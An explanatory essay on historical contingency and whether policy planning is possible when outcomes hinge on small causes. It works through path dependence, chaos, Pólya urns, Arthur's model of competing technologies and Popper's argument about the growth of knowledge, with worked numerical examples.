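# Contingency and planning: can policy be made when outcomes depend on small initial causes?

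## What does it mean for an outcome to be contingent?

On 28 June 1914 a gunman in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war. If a world war can depend on one man's aim, and nobody can identify such small causes in advance, planning looks futile. Yet people have to act, and they can act only by assuming that their actions have regular effects.

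Historians, philosophers and biologists use the word "contingency" when they discuss how outcomes depend on small initial causes, but the word has many meanings. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, counted eight in the work of historians and social scientists, including chance, free will, unpredictability and the everyday sense of one thing depending on another. He thought that so many uses had made the word useless.

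The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem had already proposed a narrower meaning. In *Historical contingency* (1997) she suggested that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, meaning the more it would have differed if those conditions had been slightly different. The opposite of contingency is convergence, when many different starting points lead to the same outcome. Nobody can rerun the past under different conditions, but Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016) that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm claims about what would have happened.

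This definition separates contingency from chance. In an example from the social scientist Scott Page (*Path Dependence*, 2006), an urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds a ball of the opposite colour. The urn always drifts towards half maroon and half brown, because when there are more balls of one colour, the next ball added is more likely to be the other colour. The long-run result is therefore hardly contingent, even though chance governs every draw.

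Contingency also does not require free choice. The gunman in Sarajevo may have chosen freely, or his upbringing may have left him no real choice. In either case, a historian can ask whether Europe would have gone to war if he had stayed at home.

Whether an outcome is contingent depends on how specifically it is described. Bakaiev (2019), in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, points out that nationalism, imperialism and the conflict in the Balkans were all likely to produce a European war at some point, but not one that began on 28 July 1914 in particular. The more specific the description, the fewer the causes that would have brought the event about anyway. So the question of whether the First World War was contingent has no single answer, and preventing any great war is a different problem for a government from preventing a particular one.

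### Contingency in a deterministic world

An outcome can be highly contingent even in a deterministic world. *Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) defines determinism as the belief that any state of reality is compatible with only one state at a later time. This definition leaves open how far apart two slightly different starting states end up. We can picture the possible histories of a deterministic world as lines that run from left to right and never fork. The lines may fan out, so that two that begin close together end far apart, or they may draw together. Outcomes are highly contingent only if the lines fan out, although each history is equally fixed by its starting state in both cases.

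Only one of these lines is real, but Bouterse argues that the others can still show what could have happened, because people never know exactly which line they are on. The statement that somebody tried to kill an archduke in June 1914 is true on a great many lines, and the archduke lives on some of them. Two determinists can therefore disagree about whether the war was contingent. One can hold that it was avoidable, while the other holds that it also came on the nearby lines where Franz Ferdinand survived.

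Historical determinism is the separate view that general laws or deep conditions fix the course of history, leaving little for decisions or accidents to change. In the picture of lines, this means that the lines converge. A person could hold this view and still believe that individual events happen by chance, as they do in the case of the urn.

A deterministic world can also surprise people for a more ordinary reason. Ballinger retells the story of a hunter who fires straight at a buck and misses because a breeze pushes a branch into the bullet's path. Unbroken chains of causes led to both the shot and the branch's movement, but the hunter knew about only one of them. The historian J. B. Bury, whom Ballinger also discusses, gave the extreme case in 1916. If a meteorite had killed Napoleon early in his career, his death would have been the purest of contingencies, since nothing connected the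 meteorite's path with his. Death at the hands of an assassin who hated his policies would have been a less pure one. On this view, an event is contingent because somebody is ignorant of the other chain, and that ignorance harms a planner as much as real chance would.

### Foresight and influence

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made contingency famous in biology with a thought experiment he called replaying life's tape. He imagined rewinding the history of life to some distant point and letting it run again, and he thought that nothing like the present world would appear. The philosopher John Beatty noticed that this claim could mean two different things, and the dispute over planning depends on the difference between them.

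In one sense, a contingent outcome is unpredictable, because events can lead to different outcomes from an identical starting point. Gould's example was the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when a great variety of animal body forms appeared and most of them then died out. If the survivors were better adapted, they would survive every time history was replayed. Gould suspected that survival was closer to a lottery, in which case *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates, might well have died out.

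Contingency can also mean causal dependence on the past: different starting points lead to different outcomes. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, shows that this is not trivial by describing a case where it fails. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its final position doesn't show where it started. Gould held that evolution does depend on where it started. Whales and fish both live in the sea without legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have remnants of a pelvis that natural selection has not erased.

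Unpredictability and causal dependence can occur together, and Beatty offers a combined definition in which earlier states are necessary for the outcome but not enough to guarantee it. But the two have very different consequences for planning. Unpredictability means that the same present can lead to several futures, so even complete knowledge of the present would not tell a planner which one will happen, though it might give the odds. Causal dependence alone does not prevent prediction, because someone who knew the starting point well enough could work out what follows. It also makes influence possible, because what people do now affects what comes later. The marble's resting place, by contrast, is easy to predict but cannot be changed by choosing where to release it. Anyone who argues from contingency that planning is futile therefore has to say which kind they mean, since evidence for one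 is not automatically evidence for the other.

Ben-Menahem's definition is closer to causal dependence, since it compares starting points that differ slightly. In a later essay (Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*), Beatty objects that sensitivity to initial conditions does not explain where the slight differences come from. If the world is deterministic, it seems to take a small miracle to produce the altered starting point, whereas real chance would produce the differences without one. The objection is serious for explaining the past, but it seems less pressing for policy, where somebody comparing two options already has two slightly different starting points in view and wants to know how much their outcomes will differ.

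### Which part of the past matters?

Causal dependence still leaves open which earlier events an outcome depends on, and for how long. Economists and political scientists study this under the name of path dependence, the dependence of an outcome on the sequence of earlier events and not only on present conditions. Page complained that the term had decayed into a fashionable way of remarking that history matters, and he set out to sharpen it. He writes a process as a rule

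x(t+1) = G_t(h_t),

where h_t is the history of outcomes up to time t and G_t turns that history into the next outcome, or into a set of probabilities for it. Different kinds of dependence are then different restrictions on how G_t may use the history. His urns make them concrete. Each begins with one maroon and one brown ball, and whoever draws a ball always puts it back.

| Rule for the urn | What later draws depend on |
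|---|---|
| After the first draw, throw away the ball of the other colour | The first outcome alone |
| Draw until one colour comes up three times running, then throw away the other | The early events, up to that point |
| After each draw, add one ball of the same colour | How often each colour has come up, in any order |
| After draw number t, add 2^(t−1) balls of the same colour | The whole path, including its order |

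The third rule is the Pólya process, the standard textbook example of path dependence, yet Page makes the surprising observation that the order of the draws does not matter in it. Three maroon draws and one brown draw leave four maroon balls and two brown ones in any order. The orders are also equally likely. Drawing maroon three times and then brown has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, and drawing brown and then maroon three times has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. Under the fourth rule, the final numbers of balls depend on the order of the draws. Only the sequence maroon, brown, maroon, maroon, brown leaves 14 maroon and 19 brown balls.

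These distinctions change what a policymaker should worry about. Where only the first outcome counts, only founders have influence. Where early events count, people can influence the outcome for a while, but not later. In a Pólya process, every act has some effect and the order of reforms doesn't change where they lead, while under full path dependence the same reforms in a different order may lead to a different outcome.

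Page also warns against confusing early path dependence with sensitive dependence, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow into large differences later. Sensitive dependence, in the sense he takes from chaos theory, occurs in deterministic systems, where the starting state determines everything that follows. In early path dependence, early events only change the probabilities of later outcomes. For example, early cases shape later law in common-law countries because judges give weight to old rulings, but judges sometimes overturn them.

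An outcome can depend on the past in the short run but not in the long run. Page suggests that the settlement of the American West depended on history in the short run, since the places people moved to in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the three years before. The expansion itself may not have, since people would eventually have gone to California even without the gold strike at Sutter's Mill. A theorem about random processes gives this some support. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them and some route from every state to every other, then its long-run distribution of outcomes is the same whatever happened early on. Early events can have a lasting effect on that distribution only if at least one of these conditions fails.

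Lock-in is a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave. Little (2012), in *Path dependency and contingency*, gives the example of the American interstate highways. The programme favoured cars over trains in the 1950s, and it is now difficult to create a passenger railway in the United States that covers its costs.

Little also lists the petrol engine's victory over the electric car as a case of path dependence, but Page disagrees. Although electric cars sold better at first, drivers could not carry electricity in a can, the charging network stopped at the edge of the city, and most Americans lived in the country. Page says that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would probably win almost every time. Since history cannot be rerun, his conclusion rests on a judgment about how strong petrol's advantages were. The historical record would look much the same whether he or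 Little is right.

### Two routes to futility

Planning here means choosing what to do now based on the results we expect later. A plan can be a blueprint, which specifies an end state and the steps to it in advance. It can also be a rule, such as a speed limit, which people can set without forecasting who will be on the road, or a policy that people revise as events unfold, such as a sea wall that a city will raise once the water reaches a certain mark. If we counted only blueprints as plans, we could mistake an argument against blueprints for an argument against all planning. All these forms of planning require at least that an act people can describe and carry out changes the odds of a result they can also describe.

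There are two opposite ways to deny that this requirement holds. If historical determinism is true, large outcomes are like the marble, and nothing anyone does will much change where they end up. Contingency thinking, the view that large outcomes depend on small, unforeseeable causes, also leads some people to deny the requirement. At its extreme, every act matters, however small, but nobody can direct their acts toward a chosen outcome. Both views are reconstructions in this pure form, and Bakaiev, who attacks them, admits that few people today would defend either.

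The second route is the stranger one, since it is odd that an act could make all the difference and still be useless as a means. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, shows how this can happen, using the butterfly of chaos theory whose wingbeat in Brazil decides whether a tornado strikes Texas a month later. Had the butterfly kept still and everything else been the same, the tornado would very probably not have occurred. Yet over a long enough time the probability of a tornado is practically the same whether or not the butterfly flaps:

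P(tornado | flap) ≈ P(tornado | no flap) ≈ P(tornado).

Whether a butterfly's wingbeat leads to a tornado depends on details far too fine for anyone to control, and a tornado is about as likely if the butterfly flaps its wings as if it doesn't. Changing such an event in the distant past could therefore change the outcome, but it wouldn't make any particular outcome more likely.

Park contrasts the wingbeat with a man's sneeze in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the odds of a tornado either, but for the opposite reason, which is that the storm would have happened however the man sneezed, or if he hadn't sneezed at all. Under historical determinism, every human decision is like the sneeze, while under extreme contingency, every decision is like the wingbeat. Park's result applies to chaotic systems over long periods, and it doesn't settle whether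 wars, laws and technologies behave like the weather in this respect.

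## How can a small early cause decide a large outcome?

A small cause can grow into a large effect in at least two ways, which arguments about planning often conflate. In sensitive dependence, tiny differences keep growing, as in the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a tornado. With increasing returns, each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, as when a technology attracts new users because it already has so many. Both can make an outcome highly contingent, but only increasing returns let people make a chosen outcome more likely, if they act early.

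### Sensitive dependence

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered sensitive dependence on initial conditions by accident in the early 1960s. He had reduced the atmosphere to twelve equations, as Galileo Unbound's *Edward Lorenz' Chaotic Butterfly* recounts, and one day he restarted a computer run from the middle by typing in numbers from a printout. The computer had stored .506127, but the printout gave only .506. According to the American Physical Society, Lorenz at first blamed a vacuum tube when the new simulated weather lost all resemblance to the old within a few simulated months.

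Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed the same behaviour in only three equations, which describe a fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. The solution circles one state and then another, switching between them at irregular intervals. Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in one variable almost exactly determined the height of the next, and he replaced this relationship with a simpler rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles any number below one half, and subtracts any number above one half from 1 before doubling the result.

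Starting from 0.300, the rule gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.796, 0.408 and so on. The gap between the sequences starts at 0.001 and doubles at each step, reaching 0.128 at the seventh. By the tenth step, one sequence is at 0.8 and the other at 0.224.

Steady growth of this kind puts a limit on forecasting. If errors grow at a rate λ, an error of size δ in the starting measurements becomes δe^(λt) after a time t. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful. The forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, and solving for the time at which that happens gives the prediction horizon, T:

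T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurement helps little, because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Suppose errors double every two days, so that their growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If thermometers are wrong by a tenth of a degree and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by five degrees, the horizon is about 11.3 days. Thermometers ten times as accurate would extend it by (ln 10)/λ, or about 6.6 days, and the next tenfold improvement would add only the same again. To forecast ninety days ahead, meteorologists would have to know today's temperatures to within less than a trillionth of a degree.

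The formula assumes that small and large errors grow at the same rate, which may not be true of the real atmosphere. Lorenz concluded that precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future are impossible unless we know present conditions exactly, but he admitted that his results did not show whether "sufficiently distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

He also gave an argument that does not depend on equations, or even on determinism. Suppose that twice since records began, the atmosphere has been in states so alike that observers could not have told them apart. Since the weather does not repeat in a cycle, it must eventually have developed differently after each. A forecaster working from the observations would have made the same forecast both times, and so would have been wrong at least once.

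### Why climate is easier to predict than weather

Scientists can forecast the climate decades ahead, even though nobody can forecast the weather three months ahead, because a climate forecast describes averages and ranges over many years. These depend much less on the starting state than the weather on a particular day does. For example, we can be confident that July in Chicago will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain there on July 4.

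We can sometimes predict how a change will affect the range of outcomes even when we can't predict the individual outcomes. Suppose we multiply by 1.8 instead of 2 in Lorenz's rule for numbers between 0 and 1. Small errors still grow at every step, so the hundredth number is still practically impossible to predict from a rough measurement of the first. But no number after the first can now be higher than 0.9, because the most the rule can produce is 1.8 × 0.5.

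Lorenz describes an experiment in which a rotating basin of water is heated near the rim and cooled near the centre. Depending on the conditions, the water flows steadily, forms regular waves, or moves irregularly without ever repeating itself. The experimenters cannot predict where each eddy in the irregular flow will be, but they can choose which kind of flow they get. Lorenz also notes that turbulence often has regular statistics despite its irregular details.

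Greenhouse gases change the climate as the heating changes the flow in the basin. They alter how much heat the atmosphere keeps every day they remain in it. A government that cuts emissions can expect less warming, even though it can't know which storms it will prevent or cause, because its policy changes the weather on every later day in ways nobody can trace.

A system's long-run averages are independent of early events only if it tends towards the same long-run pattern from every starting point. Increasing returns can create several long-run patterns that the system cannot move between, and then even the averages depend on early events.

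### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball.

After two draws, the urn has gained two red balls, one of each colour, or two blue balls. Two reds have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two blues, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After three draws, the number of reds drawn can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n+1), whatever k is, so every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. In the long run, the share of red balls in the urn is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

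Now suppose somebody who wants more red adds one extra red ball to the urn. The size of the effect depends on when they add it.

| Draws so far | Expected final share of red | Expected share after adding one red ball | Standard deviation of the final share, without the extra ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.29 |
| 10, of which 6 red | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.14 |
| 100, of which 60 red | 0.598 | 0.602 | 0.05 |

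The outcome is easiest to influence at the start, when it is also hardest to predict. Adding one red ball then raises the expected share of red from 0.50 to 0.67. After a hundred draws, one ball barely matters, and it would take about 72 red balls to move the expected share as far as one did at the start. Over the same period, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the final share is likely to vary around the expected one, falls from 0.29 to 0.05.

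An early act can thus greatly shift the expected outcome while the actual outcome stays unpredictable. Even with the extra red ball at the start, the urn has a one in four chance of ending up mostly blue. The person who added the ball can't promise a mostly red urn, and if the urn does turn out that way, they can't be sure they were responsible. But they had good reason to add the ball because it made red more likely, whereas a butterfly's flap doesn't make any particular outcome more likely in a way that we can foresee.

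A planner who acts early faces two difficulties. The first random draw changes the urn exactly as much as a deliberate extra ball would, so early accidents are as powerful as anything the planner does. The planner also has to know which early acts favour the outcome they want. In the urn this only means knowing which balls are red, but it is usually much harder.

Small events also lose their power over time in the urn, but not in the weather. A butterfly that flaps its wings next year will disturb the atmosphere as much as one that flaps them today. The political scientist Paul Pierson points out in a footnote to *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that processes with increasing returns settle down, whereas chaotic ones may never reach an equilibrium.

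### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model in which sensible people, each choosing what is best for them, produce much the same result as the urn, where nobody chooses anything. Arthur (1983) first set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, but economists usually cite the 1989 version. Four leading journals rejected the paper during those six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

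In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People come to the market one at a time, when their old machines wear out, and each permanently chooses A or B. There are two types of people, R and S, in equal numbers. If nobody had adopted either technology, R-types would prefer A and S-types would prefer B. But each technology improves as more people adopt it, so the payoffs also depend on n_A and n_B, the numbers who have already chosen A and B.

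| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The terms a and b are the payoffs each type gets from a technology that nobody else uses, with a_R larger than b_R and b_S larger than a_S. The terms r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. Returns are increasing when r and s are positive.

At first, R-types choose A and S-types choose B. Since the two types arrive in random order, A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. But if A gets far enough ahead, even S-types do better by choosing it. This happens when

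n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

From then on everyone chooses A, which makes A still more attractive, so the market is locked in. B wins in the same way if its lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Arthur proves that, with probability one, the market eventually locks in to either A or B.

Suppose R-types get 20 from A and 9 from B, S-types get 9 from A and 20 from B, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 2 to its payoff. S-types also choose A once it is six adopters ahead. On average, lock-in comes after 36 people have chosen, however many choose later. If A is ahead by d before lock-in, its chance of winning is (d + 6)/12. That chance is one half at the start, 7/12 if A begins with one extra user, and 3/4 if A gets three ahead.

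With these numbers, each additional user of A adds 1/12 to A's chance of winning until lock-in, and nothing after that. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, influence fades gradually. After lock-in, the subsidy needed to bring an S-type back to B rises as A's lead grows, from just over 1 when A is six ahead to just over 89 when A is fifty ahead.

The order in which adopters arrive need not be truly random. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everybody's preferences and payoffs but not when each person's old machine will wear out. He defines "historical small events" as those the observer doesn't know about, so they could all have causes. The observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market, and can calculate the odds, but cannot say which it will be. Arthur compares this to weather forecasting, where eddies too small for the instruments to detect grow into large uncertainties.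 The comparison is fair for prediction, but a late adopter cannot change which technology wins, whereas a small eddy can upset the forecast at any time.

The result depends on increasing returns. If each technology instead gets worse or more expensive as more people use it, whichever one falls behind becomes more attractive, and the market ends up evenly split. Hydroelectric power is an example, because the best dam sites are used first. Even with increasing returns, two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption run out soon enough or if their users' needs differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, existed side by side until the 1920s, partly because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton.

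Increasing returns do not always make the outcome depend on early events. Page describes an urn of brown and maroon balls in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time. Drawing brown adds brown balls in ever larger batches, while drawing maroon adds only one ball of each colour, so brown always takes over in the end. Showing that the winner benefited from increasing returns therefore doesn't show that a small early cause decided the outcome, because the winner might have won from any starting point if its returns were strong enough.

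### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

Arthur's model is about machines, but Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to increasing returns than markets are. He begins with Arthur's four conditions. The first is high set-up costs, which give people a reason to stay with what they have already paid for. The other three are that people learn by using a thing, gain when others use the same thing, and try to pick the option they expect others to pick. The economist Douglass North had already applied these conditions to institutions. He observed that if a society's rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates and then have an interest in keeping the rules.

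Pierson finds the same conditions throughout politics. Starting a party or a pressure group is expensive, and few people want to join one that will fail, so whether people join depends on how many others they expect to join. Coming second is often worth little, as it was for the Mensheviks in 1917. Laws and policies apply to everyone, including those who dislike them, and people build careers and businesses around them. People also tend to fit new information into their existing political beliefs, which reinforces those beliefs.

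The winners of a political contest can use their authority to change the rules in their own favour, so a small initial advantage can become a large one. Arthur's model has no counterpart to this, because the owner of technology A cannot forbid people to buy B.

American health insurance shows how such a process can begin. Page retells the political scientist Jacob Hacker's history, in which Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal created public pensions but not national health care. During the Second World War, the government barred firms from raising wages but let them improve benefits, so firms that needed workers offered health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, more employers provided it, and the health-care system that developed catered to firms. Page objects to explaining this history by increasing returns alone, because the wage controls worked by closing off an alternative. Either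 way, a wartime measure against rising wages helped shape how Americans paid for medical care for decades.

Pierson argues that a bad path is also harder to leave in politics than in a market. A firm that performs badly may lose its customers to a better one, but a badly designed ministry seldom has a rival. Voters cannot easily tell whether a policy is working, because politics has no measure as clear as price and the effects may take years to appear. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, dismissed the long-term finances of Social Security as "some other guy's problem". People who design institutions also often deliberately make them hard to change, so that their opponents can't undo them after the next election.

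As evidence that political organisations last, Pierson cites a study by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who looked for every voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1% of Americans, or more than 0.5% for groups open to only one sex. She found 58. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it when Pierson wrote. This is better evidence of persistence than of contingency. The associations may have lasted because they reinforced themselves, or because Americans kept wanting what they offered. Even if they did reinforce themselves, their survival doesn't show that other associations could easily have taken their place at the start.

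Governments can sometimes move a whole society from one path to another, because they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of the metric system, which might never have happened through the market alone. But he thinks this was a fairly easy case, since the main difficulty was getting people to change at the same time, and the change did not cost much. Where switching is expensive, he doubts governments will often be willing or able to make it happen.

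### Path dependence does not imply inefficiency

The economic historian Paul David, who made the QWERTY keyboard a famous (and disputed) example of path dependence, argues that an outcome decided by accident need not be worse than the alternatives. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) defines path dependence without reference to whether the outcomes are good or bad. A system can be locked in to the best state available, to one no worse than the others, or to one that everybody would rather have avoided.

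Lock-in can be harmless, as one of Arthur's examples shows. Cars arrive on an island where nobody prefers driving on the left or the right. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone adopts it. The outcome is highly contingent and very hard to reverse, but nobody is worse off if the two sides are equally good.

An outcome can also be both inefficient and predictable. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and option A gives each person a benefit of 10 plus 1 for each of its earlier users, while option B gives 8 plus 3 for each of its earlier users. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else, because B never gets a first user. Ten people receive a total benefit of 145, but would have received 215 if they had all chosen B. Anyone who knew these benefits could have predicted the outcome and prevented it, because if the first person had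 accepted 8 instead of 10, B would have been the better choice for everyone who followed.

David's main opponents, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argue that serious inefficiency of this kind must be rare, because if a better technology is available and the gains from switching exceed all the costs, somebody can make money by organising the switch. Investors can also support a technology that loses money at first if they expect it to do better later. Pierson accepts that the argument has some force for markets, but points out that nobody can patent a better constitution and collect the profits.

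David replies that Liebowitz and Margolis use the wrong standard. They count a path as seriously inefficient only if leaving it would be worthwhile after all the costs of switching. But those costs may result from an earlier choice that people could have made differently. A society can lose a great deal by taking the wrong path and still be right to stay on it, because leaving has become too expensive.

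He adds that people usually patch a bad choice to limit the damage. Before 2000, for example, programmers had to repair old software that might fail when the date changed, even though a different date format might have been trivial to adopt when the programs were new. Economic statistics count such repairs as productive work, so part of the cost of an early mistake can look like progress.

David also thinks the phrase "accidents of history" misleads people about who causes lock-in, because the small early cause can be a deliberate decision made with other things in mind. The engineers who gave the first IBM personal computers so little memory and the companies behind the rival Betamax and VHS video formats had sensible reasons for their choices, but they did not foresee what others would build on them. Neither video group, for instance, expected film rental to matter much.

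## Why might contingency make planning futile?

The engineers who gave the first IBM personal computers so little memory did not foresee what other people would build on their choice. If large outcomes regularly depend on small decisions like that one, planning can look pointless. No single author defends the whole argument for this view, but we can reconstruct it from claims that several people do defend:

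1. Large outcomes depend on small causes.
2. Nobody can identify those causes in advance.
3. People can plan only if they can foresee the effects of what they do.
4. Therefore, planning cannot achieve its aims.

### Support for the premises

*Fluke*, by the political scientist Brian Klaas (2024), opens with a large outcome that had small causes. In Klaas's account, Henry Stimson and his wife spent a few days as tourists in Kyoto in 1926. By 1945 Stimson was the US secretary of war, and a committee had chosen Kyoto as the first target for the atomic bomb. Stimson objected, appealed twice to President Truman, and got the city taken off the list. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima instead. Three days later, the crew carrying the second bomb found their target, Kokura, under unexpected cloud and flew on to Nagasaki. Klaas concludes that a holiday and a cloud determined the fate of about two hundred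 thousand people, though nobody can check whether Stimson would have protected Kyoto without the holiday.

Klaas doesn't think that everything is this contingent. In a podcast interview, Riskgaming's *I am basically a cosmic Fluke*, he recalls a historian friend objecting that the United States would have won the war anyway. Klaas agreed but replied that how a country wins a war also affects what comes later. Motoo Kimura, whose work changed evolutionary biology, was a student in Kyoto in August 1945. Klaas also accepts that evolution sometimes converges. Humans and octopuses have very similar eyes, although their ancestors separated about 600 million years ago. So he supports the claim that many large outcomes, though not all, depend on small causes, especially if we describe the outcomes in detail.

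He also argues that most turning points are invisible, because we never see the lives we would have led otherwise. Someone who misses a bus may avoid a crash and never find out. If people can't identify such moments afterwards, they can hardly predict them.

In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) similarly says that we don't yet know which parts of today's world will matter, because that depends on which future arrives. If influencer culture dominates the next fifty years, historians will trace its origins to the smartphones of the 2010s. If it fades, people will remember it as they now remember the hipsters of the early 2000s.

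In *Why prediction is pointless*, Collins reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock divides sceptics about forecasting into those who think the nature of the world makes prediction impossible and those who think the human mind misses whatever patterns exist. The argument that planning is futile is much stronger if the world itself is unpredictable, because no method would help then, whereas better methods might make up for the weaknesses of the mind.

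The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that planning requires foresight, but he rejects the view that planning is futile. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, had called predictability irrelevant to preparing for the future. They thought that a society could rely on its existing knowledge, on learning from experience, on close attention to the present and on institutions that adapt. Bostrom (2009) replies in *The Future of Humanity* that each of these depends on prediction. For example, experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and it takes some foresight to know which institutions will adapt well. Whether contingency makes planning futile therefore depends on how much foresight planning needs and whether contingency leaves us with that much.

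### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. This argument doesn't depend on small causes. Popper used it against historicism, his name for the view that the main task of the social sciences is to predict history by discovering the laws or trends behind it. He concluded that a science of history modelled on theoretical physics is impossible and that historicism has the wrong aim. He summarised the argument in a 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also appears in the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972).

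Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that we can't predict the growth of knowledge. He found this convincing in itself, since we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. He also claimed to have a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor could get the answer only after the event. Popper applied the proof to whole groups of predictors who predict one another, and so to societies. Humanity has no outsider with a faster computer who might predict its results for it.

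This argument would hold even if small accidents never mattered, so it separately supports the claim that planners can't foresee the effects of what they do. Popper himself applied it to planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought large-scale social planning misguided partly because we would have to plan for our own future knowledge, and we can't prepare adequately for discoveries we don't expect.

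But Popper stated limits to the argument. It rules out predicting historical events only to the extent that new knowledge could influence them. It also allows conditional predictions, in which one thing will follow if another happens. Popper considered these typical of science, and thought that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so our ability to predict eclipses is no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

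Policymakers usually ask what will happen if they adopt a particular policy. A finance minister considering a fuel tax doesn't need to predict the whole course of history. New knowledge can still make the forecast wrong. If somebody invents a much better battery, a forecast of the tax's effects over forty years might fail, though this is less of a worry over two years. Popper's argument is therefore a greater threat to a plan the longer it runs and the more it depends on technology. Popper himself rejected blueprints for whole societies but supported gradual reform.

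Planners can also know roughly what a discovery will make possible without knowing what the discovery will be. A transport ministry can expect a much better battery to make electric cars more popular without knowing what the battery would be made of. For many policies, a rough idea like this would be enough.

### What people who stress contingency recommend

Few of the people who stress contingency conclude that we should stop planning. Mike Treder (2010), who wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, comes closer than most. In *History is Contingent, Built on Flukes, Accidents, and Surprises*, he quotes the old rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, and says we cannot plan for specific outcomes. Yet he thinks we can form a rough idea of which futures are more likely, and he recommends policies that give society the widest range of responses. He calls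 this contingency planning, in the ordinary sense of preparing for several possible events.

Klaas wants policymakers to experiment more and to avoid catastrophes. In the interview, he compares them with doctors facing a rare cancer, who have to choose a treatment without knowing what will happen. He also thinks societies should give up some efficiency for resilience, and describes a Latin American power grid whose designers spent more so that a failure in one part would not spread. In his account, the extra spending more than paid for itself at the first blackout.

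Klaas treats some subjects as more predictable than others. He describes a people in Southeast Asia who grow rubber and rice. They understand rubber well and plant it where they know it will thrive. Rice is less reliable, so they choose where to plant it by watching the movements of sacred birds, which in effect makes the choice random. Researchers found that they got better rice harvests than their neighbours. He concludes that people should plan closely where they understand a system and try things at random where they don't.

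Gilman thinks three things produce every historical outcome: deep structures such as demography and technology, the choices people make, and accidents. He complains that social scientists have neglected accidents, but he rejects what he calls "the paralysis of pure contingency". He recommends working out which deep structures matter most today, then writing several scenarios for how choices and accidents might interact with them, so that a plan of action is ready whatever happens.

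War is an especially hard case for planners. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts defines strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends. He replies to ten arguments that strategy is impracticable, but still concludes that any particular strategy has weak prospects at best. Weak prospects do not by themselves make planning futile, because whether a small chance of success is worth taking depends on what is at stake and how good the other options are.

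### Predicting outcomes and predicting effects

These writers can accept most of the premises and still recommend policies because the futility argument contains a gap. It assumes that if we can't identify the small causes that will decide an outcome, we can't know how a policy will affect that outcome. But we can know that a policy makes an outcome more likely without being able to predict the outcome, as somebody who adds a red ball to a Pólya urn does. What a government needs to know is the expected effect,

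E(outcome | policy) − E(outcome | no policy),

where E stands for the average over all the ways that things might turn out.

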